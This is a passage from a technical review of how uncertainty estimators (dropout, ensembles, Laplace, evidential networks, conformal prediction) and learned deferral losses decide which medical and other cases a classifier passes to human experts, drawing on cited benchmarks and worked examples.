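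Singh and Castillo also derive the lowest possible agreement, which occurs when the models' errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. By their formula, 78 models that each have 65% accuracy, about that of the scoring models they began with, could agree in as few as 54% of comparisons. The actual models agreed far more because they mostly made the same mistakes, even though they weighted the prisoners' characteristics very differently.

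One possible reason, suggested by the researchers, is that they restricted the pool to models in which a worse record could never lower a person's score and error rates were similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Earlier studies of COMPAS, an American recidivism score, found more disagreement among models chosen only for their overall error. The Catalan pool also came from time-limited searches, so the full Rashomon set may contain more conflict.

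Most of the disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the cut-off between the two predictions. If the tool deferred when a score was near the cut-off, many of these conflicts would disappear, because every model would defer the same person. New conflicts could appear at the two edges of the range of deferred scores, where models that give the same prediction may differ on whether to defer.

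Recalibrating models may not make them agree, since models A and B at the start of this section are both perfectly calibrated and still give opposite answers for 32% of patients. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, trained up to 20 models of several kinds on each of nine credit datasets, kept those whose area under the curve was within 5% of the best, and applied three standard recalibration methods to each model separately. Recalibration reduced disagreement when the original probabilities were systematically wrong, but it could increase both calibration error and disagreement when they were already good.

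Cavus's explanation is that a flexible method fits the noise in a small calibration set and shifts each model's probabilities differently near the threshold. The smallest dataset had 1,000 borrowers, which left only 200 for recalibration. However, his tolerance for treating models as equally good is wide. On one dataset the best model scored 0.995, so a model scoring 0.945 would also qualify. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that are not equally good. Still, a developer who recalibrates a sound model on a few hundred cases may change decisions for no benefit.

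### When a developer updates a model

When an update replaces one good model with another, some individual predictions change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies predictive churn, the share of cases whose prediction changes after an update. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn could be as low as 1%, with the new model correcting 1% of cases and changing no other predictions. It could also be as high as 19%, with the new model correcting all the old model's mistakes (10% of cases) and making new ones on another 9%.

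For yes-or-no answers, churn between two models can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because wherever their answers differ, one of them is wrong. Error rates don't limit how often the models' deferral decisions differ. Two models could give the same answer in every case, and so be equally accurate, while one defers exactly the cases the other keeps.

In experiments on income, credit and mortgage data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that retrained copies of a standard network gave conflicting answers in 2.1% to 5.3% of cases. Adding the last 5% of the training data changed 0.7% to 2.9% of answers, and doubling the training data changed 4.2% to 5.8%. The retrained copies had already conflicted on 73% to 85% of the cases whose answers changed after the small update, and on 47% to 68% of those that changed after the large one. Before collecting any new data, a developer can therefore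 find many of the cases that a small update will affect. Picking a different copy at random doesn't reduce the expected number of changed answers, which is the same for every copy.

They also tried a network designed to express more uncertainty about cases that are unlike its training data. Its overall performance was similar, but its retrained copies conflicted in 10% to 14% of cases, about 1.9 times the standard network's rate on the credit data and nearly seven times its rate on the mortgage data. The researchers suggest that small changes more easily pushed its probabilities across the cut-off. Its uncertainty estimates tended to be high for its own unstable cases, so a system that deferred uncertain cases would have caught many of them. But its probabilities did poorly at identifying the standard network's unstable cases.

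### Do different architectures defer the same cases?

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, report gains from deferral that hardly depend on the architecture. Their task was knowledge tracing, predicting from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. They trained one recurrent network and two attention-based networks, which weigh past answers by relevance, on mathematics exercises from the learning platform Eedi. With dropout left on, they deferred to a teacher the 20% of predictions with the largest spread. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points in all three networks.

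The deferred predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others, and more often at every level of question difficulty. The networks deferred between 16% and 23% of predictions for each quarter of students by ability, so deferral did not fall mainly on weak students. This is good evidence that the policy works with any of these architectures, at least on this platform and when judged by accuracy rather than learning.

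It is much weaker evidence that the same students get a teacher's attention. With round numbers in the reported range, a network might get 275 of 1,000 predictions wrong and defer 200, of which 75 are wrong. It would keep 800 with 200 errors, so its accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 75%. A second network could make the same 275 errors and get the same gain by deferring 200 entirely different predictions, 75 of them wrong. Switching between the two networks would then flip 400 of the 1,000 deferral decisions. If both deferred the same 200, switching would flip none. Two unrelated choices of 200 would share about 40 predictions.

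Another result from Mitton and colleagues suggests that the overlap may be limited. They tried to predict each network's epistemic uncertainty from features such as question difficulty and student ability. Even a flexible model left 77% to 90% of the variation unexplained, which they call specific to the architecture. If they are right, the three networks should often defer different predictions. But the networks might share some of this unexplained variation, for example by responding to the same pattern in a student's past answers. Comparing the three lists of deferred predictions case by case would show how much they overlap.

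## How estimator settings fix the size of the reported uncertainty

A clinic that has chosen a network must still choose an estimator, the method that turns the network's outputs into an uncertainty score. Most estimators measure how much a prediction varies when the model changes, for example when random units are switched off or when the network is replaced by a second one with different starting weights. The developer decides how large those changes are, so the reported uncertainty grows or shrinks with the settings. If the deferral threshold is fixed, the number of deferred cases rises or falls with the reported uncertainty.

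### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is the estimator that Leibig and colleagues used for their eye network, with the spread of repeated passes as the uncertainty score. The effect of the dropout rate *p* is easiest to see when dropout acts just before an output that is a weighted sum of unit activities *h*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ. Each pass sets a unit to zero with probability *p* and divides the surviving units by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average output unchanged. The factor on each unit then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*). The units drop out independently, so their variances add:

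variance of the output = *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σ *w*ᵢ²*h*ᵢ².

The sum depends on the photograph, but the factor in front of it depends only on the dropout rate. The factor is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies every variance by nine and every standard deviation by three, with the same weights and data. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, the rates in the two eye networks that Leibig and colleagues compared, doubles the standard deviation.

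Doubling every raw spread can change which photographs a clinic defers, even if it defers a fixed share of them. The doubling keeps the raw spreads in the same order, but the classifier converts each weighted sum into a probability with a nonlinear function, so the order of the probability spreads can change. Suppose one photograph has a raw score of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and another has a raw score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviations of the probabilities are about 0.14 and 0.12. Doubling the raw spreads raises them to about 0.24 and 0.25. A clinic with a threshold of 0.20 now defers both photographs instead of neither, and a clinic that can defer only one switches from the first to the second.

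Retraining at the new rate reduces the effect. With a squared-error loss, the average loss under dropout is the squared error of the average output plus the variance above, so a higher rate penalises large weights more heavily. Suppose a toy network has *K* identical units, each with activity 1, whose weighted outputs must add up to a target *m*. The best weight is then *m*/(*K* + *r*) and the variance is *rKm*²/(*K* + *r*)², where *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and retraining multiplies the variance by 7.6 with ten units and by 2.8 with one.

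Using fewer passes also makes the reported uncertainty noisier, though it doesn't change the scale. For roughly normal outputs, a standard deviation estimated from five passes is typically off by about 35%, and one estimated from 100 passes by about 7%. Unless the clinic fixes the random numbers, it could make different deferral decisions about the same photograph on different days.

### Does the spread shrink with more data?

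Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the dropout spread need not. In the toy network, the formula for the dropout variance does not include the sample size, so a network trained on a million noisy observations of *m* ends up with practically the same spread as one trained on a few hundred.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If a developer copies every training case a thousand times and retrains at the same dropout rate, the average loss function doesn't change, so neither do the best weights or the spread. They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since few real datasets consist of copies. But new observations also leave the spread unchanged in the toy network, which suggests that the result holds well beyond copied data.

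The usual reply is that the dropout rate need not stay fixed, because a developer can tune it on held-out data or use a later method, Concrete Dropout, that learns it during training. In the toy network, training alone would drive the rate to zero, where the penalty disappears, so a method that learns the rate needs a term that keeps it above zero. If the weight of that term stays constant as the data grow, the rate and the spread both fall, as they should. This answers the lemma, but the developer must now choose the weight of the new term instead of the dropout rate. Osband and colleagues add that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it comes to an exact Bayesian calculation. A single learned rate is also better at setting the general level of the spread than the spread for one unusual patient.

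### Ensembles

A deep ensemble, whose members are copies of one network trained from different random starting weights, has no dropout rate, but its number of members affects the reported variance. Most programs compute this variance as the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their own mean. With *M* members, the result is on average 1 − 1/*M* of the variance that an unlimited number of members would give, which is half with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A clinic that halves a ten-member ensemble to save computing time should expect the reported variance to fall by about 11%, and fewer cases to cross an unchanged threshold.

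Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of ensemble size in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then computed the uncertainty for every possible five-member ensemble from each ten. They describe the results as quite robust, except in especially noisy settings such as training on 1% of the data. Aleatoric uncertainty hardly changed, but epistemic uncertainty was between 11% and 24% lower with five members than with ten in every case they list. The arithmetic above predicts the 11% drop. The drop can be larger because they measure disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, which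 is 30% lower for five members than for ten. The number of members therefore matters little for comparing cases within one ensemble, but a team that changes it should reset its threshold.

The choice of the five networks in an ensemble can matter more. On 1% of CIFAR-10, the average epistemic uncertainty of five-member ensembles was 0.195, with a standard deviation of 0.077 across different choices of networks.

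Wimmer and colleagues also varied capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern each member can learn, but only on an artificial dataset with two features and four classes. They changed tree depth in a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and layer size in an ensemble of small networks. Epistemic uncertainty barely changed, although they had expected more capacity to give the members more room to disagree. Aleatoric uncertainty fell considerably with more capacity, above all in the random forest, even though the data and their real noise stayed the same. Predictive performance stayed relatively stable. Very shallow trees could not express confident probabilities, so the calculation counted their vague predictions as noise in the outcome. A developer who picks tree depth by accuracy could thus choose among several depths that perform alike but give quite different estimates of "irreducible"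 uncertainty.

Regularisation, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero, also makes the members of an ensemble more alike. Suppose each member estimates a single number from *n* observations, adding its own noise of variance 1 to each observation, and a penalty of strength *k* draws the estimate towards zero. The variance across members is *n*/(*n* + *k*)². With one observation, raising *k* from 1 to 4 cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.04. With no observations, the variance is zero, so the members agree perfectly despite having no data.

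Bootstrapping, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data, doesn't fix this. If every photograph from a new camera shows a healthy eye, members trained on different resamples still learn the same thing from them. Osband and colleagues instead draw each member towards a different random value, in practice by adding a fixed, untrained network with random weights to each trainable one. In the one-number example, the variance then becomes 1/(*n* + *k*), which is exactly the Bayesian answer. It is 0.5 instead of 0.25 with one observation, and 1/*k* with none. The spread for unfamiliar cases now comes from the size of the random networks, which the developer has to choose.

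### Laplace and variational methods

The more openly Bayesian estimators start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and narrow it as data arrive. Their main setting is the width of the prior, which is the value of 1/(*n* + *k*) at *n* = 0, or 1/*k*. A strong penalty is therefore equivalent to a narrow prior.

A Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. The variance in any direction is one divided by the sum of the curvature and *k*, where the curvature is how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The program then draws sets of weights from this distribution and compares their predictions. Where the data constrain the weights tightly, with a curvature of 100, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.1 makes the prior's variance ten times as large but raises the variance of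 the approximation by less than 1%. Where the data barely constrain them, with a curvature of 0.1, the same change raises it from 0.9 to 5. The prior's width therefore has the most influence on unfamiliar cases, which are the ones a system ought to defer.

Variational inference trains a mean and a width for every weight together. Its objective rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior, and developers often multiply that penalty by a constant. Lowering the constant lets the widths shrink, much as adding data would. Monte Carlo dropout can also be interpreted as variational inference, with the dropout rate replacing the trained widths.

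The main experiment by Wimmer and colleagues shows most clearly how far apart two respectable estimators can be. They compared a Laplace approximation using ten draws with a deep ensemble of ten members. They used a small network with about 62,000 weights for the digits and a large one with about 64 million for CIFAR-10, and varied the share of the 60,000 training images they used.

| Training data | Laplace: total | Laplace: epistemic | Ensemble: total | Ensemble: epistemic |
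|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.775 | 0.7663 | 0.052 | 0.0174 |
| MNIST, 100% | 0.095 | 0.0723 | 0.007 | 0.0030 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.851 | 0.2143 | 0.943 | 0.2324 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 0.603 | 0.1676 | 0.775 | 0.3322 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 0.074 | 0.0275 | 0.119 | 0.0706 |

With 1% of the digits as training data, the Laplace approximation gave 44 times as much epistemic uncertainty as the ensemble. Epistemic uncertainty made up 99% of its total, against 34% for the ensemble. On 1% of CIFAR-10 the two estimates were nearly equal, and on the full CIFAR-10 the ensemble's was 2.6 times as large. No fixed factor would therefore convert a threshold for one estimator into a threshold for the other. Both estimates shrink overall as training data increases, but the ensemble's estimate on CIFAR-10 first rose when the data doubled from 1% to 2%.

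When Wimmer and colleagues blurred the digits to 5% of their resolution, total uncertainty was similar for the Laplace approximation (0.85) and the ensemble (0.77), but the epistemic share was 56% for the Laplace approximation and under 1% for the ensemble. Here, the choice of estimator would affect a clinic less if it deferred on total uncertainty than if it deferred only on epistemic uncertainty. Totals can also diverge, as they did for the digits with little training data. Prior width may explain the very large Laplace figures for those digits, since it has the most influence when data are scarce, but these experiments did not vary it.

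### Evidential networks

Running ten networks or thirty passes for every patient takes time. Evidential deep learning avoids this by training one network to output a distribution over probabilities in a single pass. With two possible answers, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which work like counts of imaginary past cases for and against the disease. The stated probability is α/(α + β), and the larger the two counts, the narrower the distribution around it. For a patient unlike any in the training data, the network should output small counts, and the width of the resulting distribution would then serve as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

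Training balances two terms. One rewards fit to the observed outcomes, and the other, with a weight λ, penalises distance from a prior distribution, usually the flat one with α = β = 1. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that several published training objectives with different justifications are the same objective in disguise, and worked out what a perfectly trained network would output. With the usual likelihood, it is

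counts = prior counts + (1/λ) × true probabilities.

The formula does not include the amount of data. The table applies the formula to an invented photograph whose true probability of disease is 0.85, with the flat prior and the clinic's threshold of 0.80.

| λ | α, β | Stated probability | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5, 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.11 | defer |
| 0.01 | 86, 16 | 0.84 | 0.04 | act |
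| 0.001 | 851, 151 | 0.85 | 0.01 | act |

Changing λ alters the spread tenfold and also changes the decision at the top of the table. The prior has a similar effect. Starting it at five counts on each side instead of one lowers the stated probability in the first row to 0.68.

The formula assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum, so Shen and colleagues checked it on real images. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the images, varied with λ.

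Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, took the right spread to be the variation among ordinary networks trained on fresh samples of the same size. This variation can be measured only in a simulation, where one can draw new data at will. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose probability followed a known curve, trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples to get the reference, and compared evidential networks of the same architecture with that reference.

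Without the penalty, one family of objectives gave almost no spread. These objectives average the loss over the network's distribution, and for the usual loss functions, spreading out the distribution can only raise that average, so the optimum is complete certainty. The other family averages the probabilities before computing the loss. Counts of 2 and 2 then fit the data exactly as well as counts of 200 and 200, because both give a probability of 0.5, and 40 runs from different starting weights on the same data ended with widely varying counts. Adding the penalty stabilized both families. Jürgens and colleagues describe its effect as a budget, because λ fixes the total uncertainty the network reports over the training cases, regardless of the correct amount. They tried values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the spread close to the reference.

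Defenders of evidential methods can cite *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which compared 18 methods on ImageNet and found the two evidential ones best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Neither group of critics disputes such results. Shen and colleagues recommend the method for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation, and Jürgens and colleagues note that such tasks require only knowing which images are more uncertain than others, not the absolute size of the uncertainty.

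A clinic that defers a fixed share of cases could then still use evidential scores, but for a clinic with a fixed threshold the scores would be arbitrary. But even the order of the scores depends on the settings. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested how well the score separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Smaller values of λ always gave a better area under the curve. That measure depends only on the order of the scores, so λ must have reordered the images and not merely rescaled their scores.

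The optimum formula also implies that the two counts add up to the same total for all familiar cases. The spread then depends only on how close the stated probability is to 0.5, so it adds no information beyond an ordinary classifier's confidence. Mucsányi and colleagues found a related pattern on ImageNet. In all twelve methods whose uncertainty they could split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, including ensembles and dropout, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. They estimated that the unavoidable correlation, which comes from the images themselves, is at most 0.45.

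Shen and colleagues propose a fix that gives up much of the speed in training but keeps it when the model is used. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. Its epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data, and networks trained this way were better than standard evidential ones at separating right from wrong answers, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories.

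### The retinopathy benchmark

The largest test of these estimators on a deferral task, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), again used eye photographs. It trained one architecture with six methods on the American photographs that Leibig and colleagues had used for training, and also built an ensemble of three networks for each method. It used total uncertainty as the deferral score. It then tested the networks on 42,670 more American photographs and on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and came from a different population.

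The team tested at least 32 combinations of settings for each method, and more than 400 in total. These covered learning rate, momentum, regularisation and the method's own settings, such as the dropout rate or the starting widths of a variational distribution. For each method, the team then retrained the model with the best combination, using at least six seeds. The search left out some choices, such as the width of the prior in one variational method, which by default came from a rule for setting a network's starting weights.

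The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the methods, before deferral and after deferring the most uncertain half of the photographs.

| Method | US, none deferred | US, half deferred | India, none deferred | India, half deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 |
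| Standard variational network | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 |

Monte Carlo dropout was the best single-network method on American photographs, but the ranking did not hold on Indian ones. There, sending half of all patients to a specialist improved dropout's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the variational network, which had been the worst of these four on the American ones. In a separate test on American patients with more severe disease than any in the training data, dropout reached 100% accuracy after deferring about half of them, while several variational methods did worse than the ordinary network.

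The usual measure of performance did not reveal this problem. Before any deferral, most methods had a higher area under the curve on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, and nearly all of them met the British health service's standard for automated screening on the Indian set. When 70% of the Indian photographs were deferred, dropout's area under the curve on the rest was 65%, down from 94% before deferral. That drop overstates the harm, since accuracy on the remaining photographs was 88.2%, up 1.4 points. Still, a clinic that deferred seven patients in ten for that gain would have wasted most of its specialists' time.

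The team chose settings by the area under the curve on American photographs, which doesn't take deferral into account. It then repeated the selection using accuracy on the cases left after deferral, on a mixture that included Indian photographs, and reports a significant effect on both deferral performance and calibration. This comparison is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring sensitivity to settings. The team retrained only the winning combinations, so the results don't show how many patients' deferral decisions would have differed between the best and second-best dropout rates.

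Any such ranking can mislead if some models are tuned more carefully than others. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) describes how several years of apparent progress in language modelling disappeared once researchers properly tuned every model's hyperparameters.

### Newer comparisons

Mucsányi and colleagues also tuned each of their 18 methods and ran the chosen settings with five seeds. For methods that output a distribution, they tried fourteen formulas for condensing it into a single score and kept the best. Most methods scored within 0.03 of each other on the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which averages accuracy over all deferral rates. The two evidential methods lost their lead here because they were less accurate to begin with. On familiar images, then, estimators differ little in average performance after careful tuning.

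The methods differed widely on unfamiliar images, and the best method's lead depended on a setting. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training data, was best at detecting corrupted photographs after training on corruptions of exactly the same severity. It lost that advantage when the severity rose by one step.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared dropout and deep ensembles with BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive ensemble whose members share most of their weights. In one task, which used the standard California dataset, the three methods gave similar aleatoric variances on ordinary test cases, between 0.010 and 0.012, but dropout gave an epistemic variance of 0.013 and both ensembles gave 0.001. The researchers then excluded cases with extreme values of two important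 features from training and used them only for testing. On these cases, the deep ensemble gave the highest epistemic variance, 0.386, followed by dropout at 0.176 and BatchEnsemble at 0.073.

On the shifted cases, the deep ensemble reported more variance than the dropout network but was far more accurate. The ensemble's total reported variance was 0.417, and its typical error was about 0.18 (a squared error of about 0.03). Dropout reported a variance of 0.226, with a typical error of about 0.54 (a squared error of about 0.29). A system that used one fixed variance threshold for all three methods would therefore tend to defer more with the deep ensemble than with dropout.

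Blørstad and colleagues used one fixed set of hyperparameters, so their figures can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its settings. The dropout rate alone could explain part of dropout's thirteenfold excess on ordinary cases, since raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine in the simplest network.

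## Thresholds, cost parameters and models trained to defer

Each estimator's uncertainty scores are on their own scale, so a developer who changes the estimator has to set a new threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold using a validation set, a sample of cases kept out of training. Because the sample is finite, the threshold has some random error, however good the scores are.

### The sampling error of a threshold

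Suppose a clinic wants to defer 20% of its photographs and has 500 validation cases. It sorts their uncertainty scores and puts the threshold just above the 400th. Another sample of 500 would give a slightly different 400th score, so the share of future photographs above the threshold varies around 20%, with a standard deviation of about

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. In 95% of samples the realised rate lies between about 16.5% and 23.5%. For 10,000 photographs, that means anything from 1,650 to 2,350 deferrals. Two clinics that use the same model but set their thresholds on separate samples of 500 will differ by about 2 points on average, so some 200 patients in 10,000 get a different decision. Halving the error takes 2,000 cases.

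Checking a limit on the error rate also involves sampling error. If the clinic keeps 400 of the 500 cases and 20 of those are wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A system with a true error rate of 7% would still have a measured rate of 5% or less in about 7% of such samples. A developer who tries many thresholds and picks the one that keeps the most cases while staying under the limit will tend to pick one whose measured error rate is below its true rate.

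### Deferral in image segmentation

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. That assumption fails badly when software labels every pixel of an image and defers pixel by pixel. Maganti tuned his thresholds on four retinal images, which together have over a million pixels at the size he used. But the pixels of one image share its lighting, focus and patient, so the thresholds are much less certain than they would be with a million independent cases.

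The form of the rule also changed the results a great deal. Besides the fixed threshold and the fixed share, Maganti tried a rule that multiplies the uncertainty *u* by how close the predicted probability *p* is to one half:

score = *u* × (1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|).

Two pixels with the same uncertainty of 0.05 get scores of 0.048 and 0.008 if their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.92. With the dropout score, this rule deferred 10.9% of pixels and cut the error rate on the rest by 48.8%. The fixed threshold deferred 33.4% and cut the error rate by 26.5%. With the score from flipped and rotated copies, the two rules performed about the same. Neither rule can flag a thin vessel that the network marks as background with high confidence.

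Maganti reports that the copies also ranked errors better than dropout did, but the size of the gap is unclear. He reports an area under the curve of 0.881 for the copies, but for the 30-pass dropout score he reports 0.722 in one comparison and 0.838 in another.

Deferring a fixed share of each image cut the error rate by 45.6%, but by only 7.9% when the images had mild noise and blur. The cut was 25% under strong corruption. It is odd that mild corruption did more harm, and this may reflect the small test. On two other collections of retinal photographs, the ranking of errors hardly worsened, but a threshold set on the first collection could still defer a very different share of pixels.

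### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration starts from a promised success rate instead of a deferral rate. The model outputs a set of answers, and the method chooses a threshold so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case, such as one minus the probability the model gives that answer.
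2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of *n* labelled cases. For a permitted failure rate α, take the (*n* + 1)(1 − α)-th smallest score as the threshold, rounding up.
3. For a new case, put into the set every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

With 500 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The guarantee needs only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501, so it is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%. The argument never uses the quality of the model. (Papers on the method call this success rate "coverage", which is a different thing from the share of cases a system keeps.)

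The 90% rate is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. With samples of 500, the rate for future patients varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A new camera breaks exchangeability between the calibration data and future patients, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Rabanser describes a simple way to turn this into deferral, which is to set a maximum set size and defer any case that exceeds it. With two possible answers and the score in step 1, a threshold of 0.8 puts both answers in the set when the probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8. Chow's rule defers the same band in the clinic example, but here the edges come from data instead of costs.

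### The same guarantee with different sets

The guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines which cases get large sets. Dabah and Tirer tested this with temperature scaling. They compared the simple score above with an adaptive one, which adds up the probabilities from the model's top answer down to the answer in question. The table shows the average number of answers per set at a 90% success rate.

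| Images and network | Fitted temperature | Simple score: before, after | Adaptive score: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13, 2.06 | 4.26, 6.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 |

The success rate stayed within 0.1 points of 90% throughout. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet50, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half got sets of the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones. A system that defers based on set size would therefore have changed its decisions for many images, even though its guarantee still held.

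Suppose a system adds answers, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to at least a threshold. A difficult image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.9, because its correct answer ranks third. An easy image with probabilities of 0.92, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 then needs only one answer. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.84, but it lowers the easy image's sums more, to 0.67 for one answer, 0.80 for two and 0.90 for three. The easy image now needs three answers, so a system that acts only on single answers would keep it before the rescaling and defer it afterwards.

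The larger sets bring some benefit. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet50 with the adaptive score, the success rates of the worst-calibrated 5% of categories differed from 90% by an average of 12.6 points before scaling and 9.0 points after.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tried six calibration methods on CIFAR-100, and all of them enlarged the adaptive sets, from an average of 4.9 answers to between 6.7 and 12.5. Sharpening the probabilities by lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 shrank the sets of one ImageNet network from 20 answers to 5. At temperatures of 0.2 and below, the sets grew again because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also concludes that softening and sharpening the probabilities have opposite effects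 on set size.

Deferring on set size can also make the error rate higher among the cases the system keeps than across all cases. Suppose 1,000 photographs have a 90% success rate, and 500 of them get a set with both answers. Those 500 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 failures fall among the 500 photographs on which the system acts, and its error rate there is 20%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the success rate among selected cases can be far below the nominal one, and describes how to correct this by computing the threshold only from calibration cases that pass the same selection. A developer can also measure the rate among kept cases directly, as Feng, Sondhi and colleagues did in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (2019) for a model that predicts death in intensive care. They estimated the rate at 95.4%, with a 95% interval from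 94.6% to 96.2%, and found 95.6% on new patients.

### Where the cost enters the training

A model trained to defer has the cost built into its loss function. The loss in Chow's rule, with its cost *c* for a deferral, jumps when a decision flips and is flat everywhere else, so gradient training can't use it and needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the network one extra output for "defer". If *s*_y is the share of probability it gives the correct answer, *s*_D the share it gives to deferring, and *m* is 1 when the human was right about that training case and 0 otherwise, then

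loss = −log *s*_y − *m* log *s*_D.

They prove that a network which minimises this loss perfectly defers exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. To encourage or discourage deferral, they put a weight *a* on the first term for cases the human got right:

loss = −(*am* + 1 − *m*) log *s*_y − *m* log *s*_D.

The decision to defer is very sensitive to *a*. If the human is right 90% of the time whatever the true answer, the optimal network defers when the probability of its best answer is below 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9*a*). This threshold is 0.90 at *a* = 1, 0.94 at *a* = 0.95 and 0.99 at *a* = 0.9. At *a* = 0.88 it exceeds 1, so the network defers every patient. In a screening programme, most photographs are clearly healthy and the network's best answer for them has a probability close to 1, so changing *a* by a few hundredths can change the decision for most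 patients.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, derive a family of losses in which the cost *c* appears directly. One member is

loss = −*c* log *s*_y − (1 − *c*) log(*s*_y + *s*_D).

The second term disappears at *c* = 1, which leaves an ordinary classifier, while at *c* = 0 the network reaches zero loss by deferring every case. The cost can also vary by case, for example as the human's error plus a charge for their time.

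### Seven methods on glaucoma photographs

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared trained deferral with uncertainty scores on 101,442 eye photographs. About 3% show glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

One trained method used the loss above, with a constant α in place of *c*. The other first trained an ensemble, then trained a small network on the ensemble's outputs and their uncertainty, using the loss −log *s*_y − β log *s*_D. At its optimum, that network defers when the probability of its best answer is below β, so β is a probability threshold, equal to 1 − *c*. Wundram and Baumgartner call both settings costs, but raising α discourages deferral, while raising β encourages it.

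The five uncertainty scores came from the classifier's own probability, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network, and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through during training. All seven methods used the same basic architecture. They were judged on the photographs not deferred, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes.

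For each trained method, they built ten models with different values of α or β. Slight changes in these values produced large changes in the deferral rate, and they found the higher rates very hard to reach. Balanced accuracy improved at first, then quickly worsened at around 15% deferral for one method and 40% for the other.

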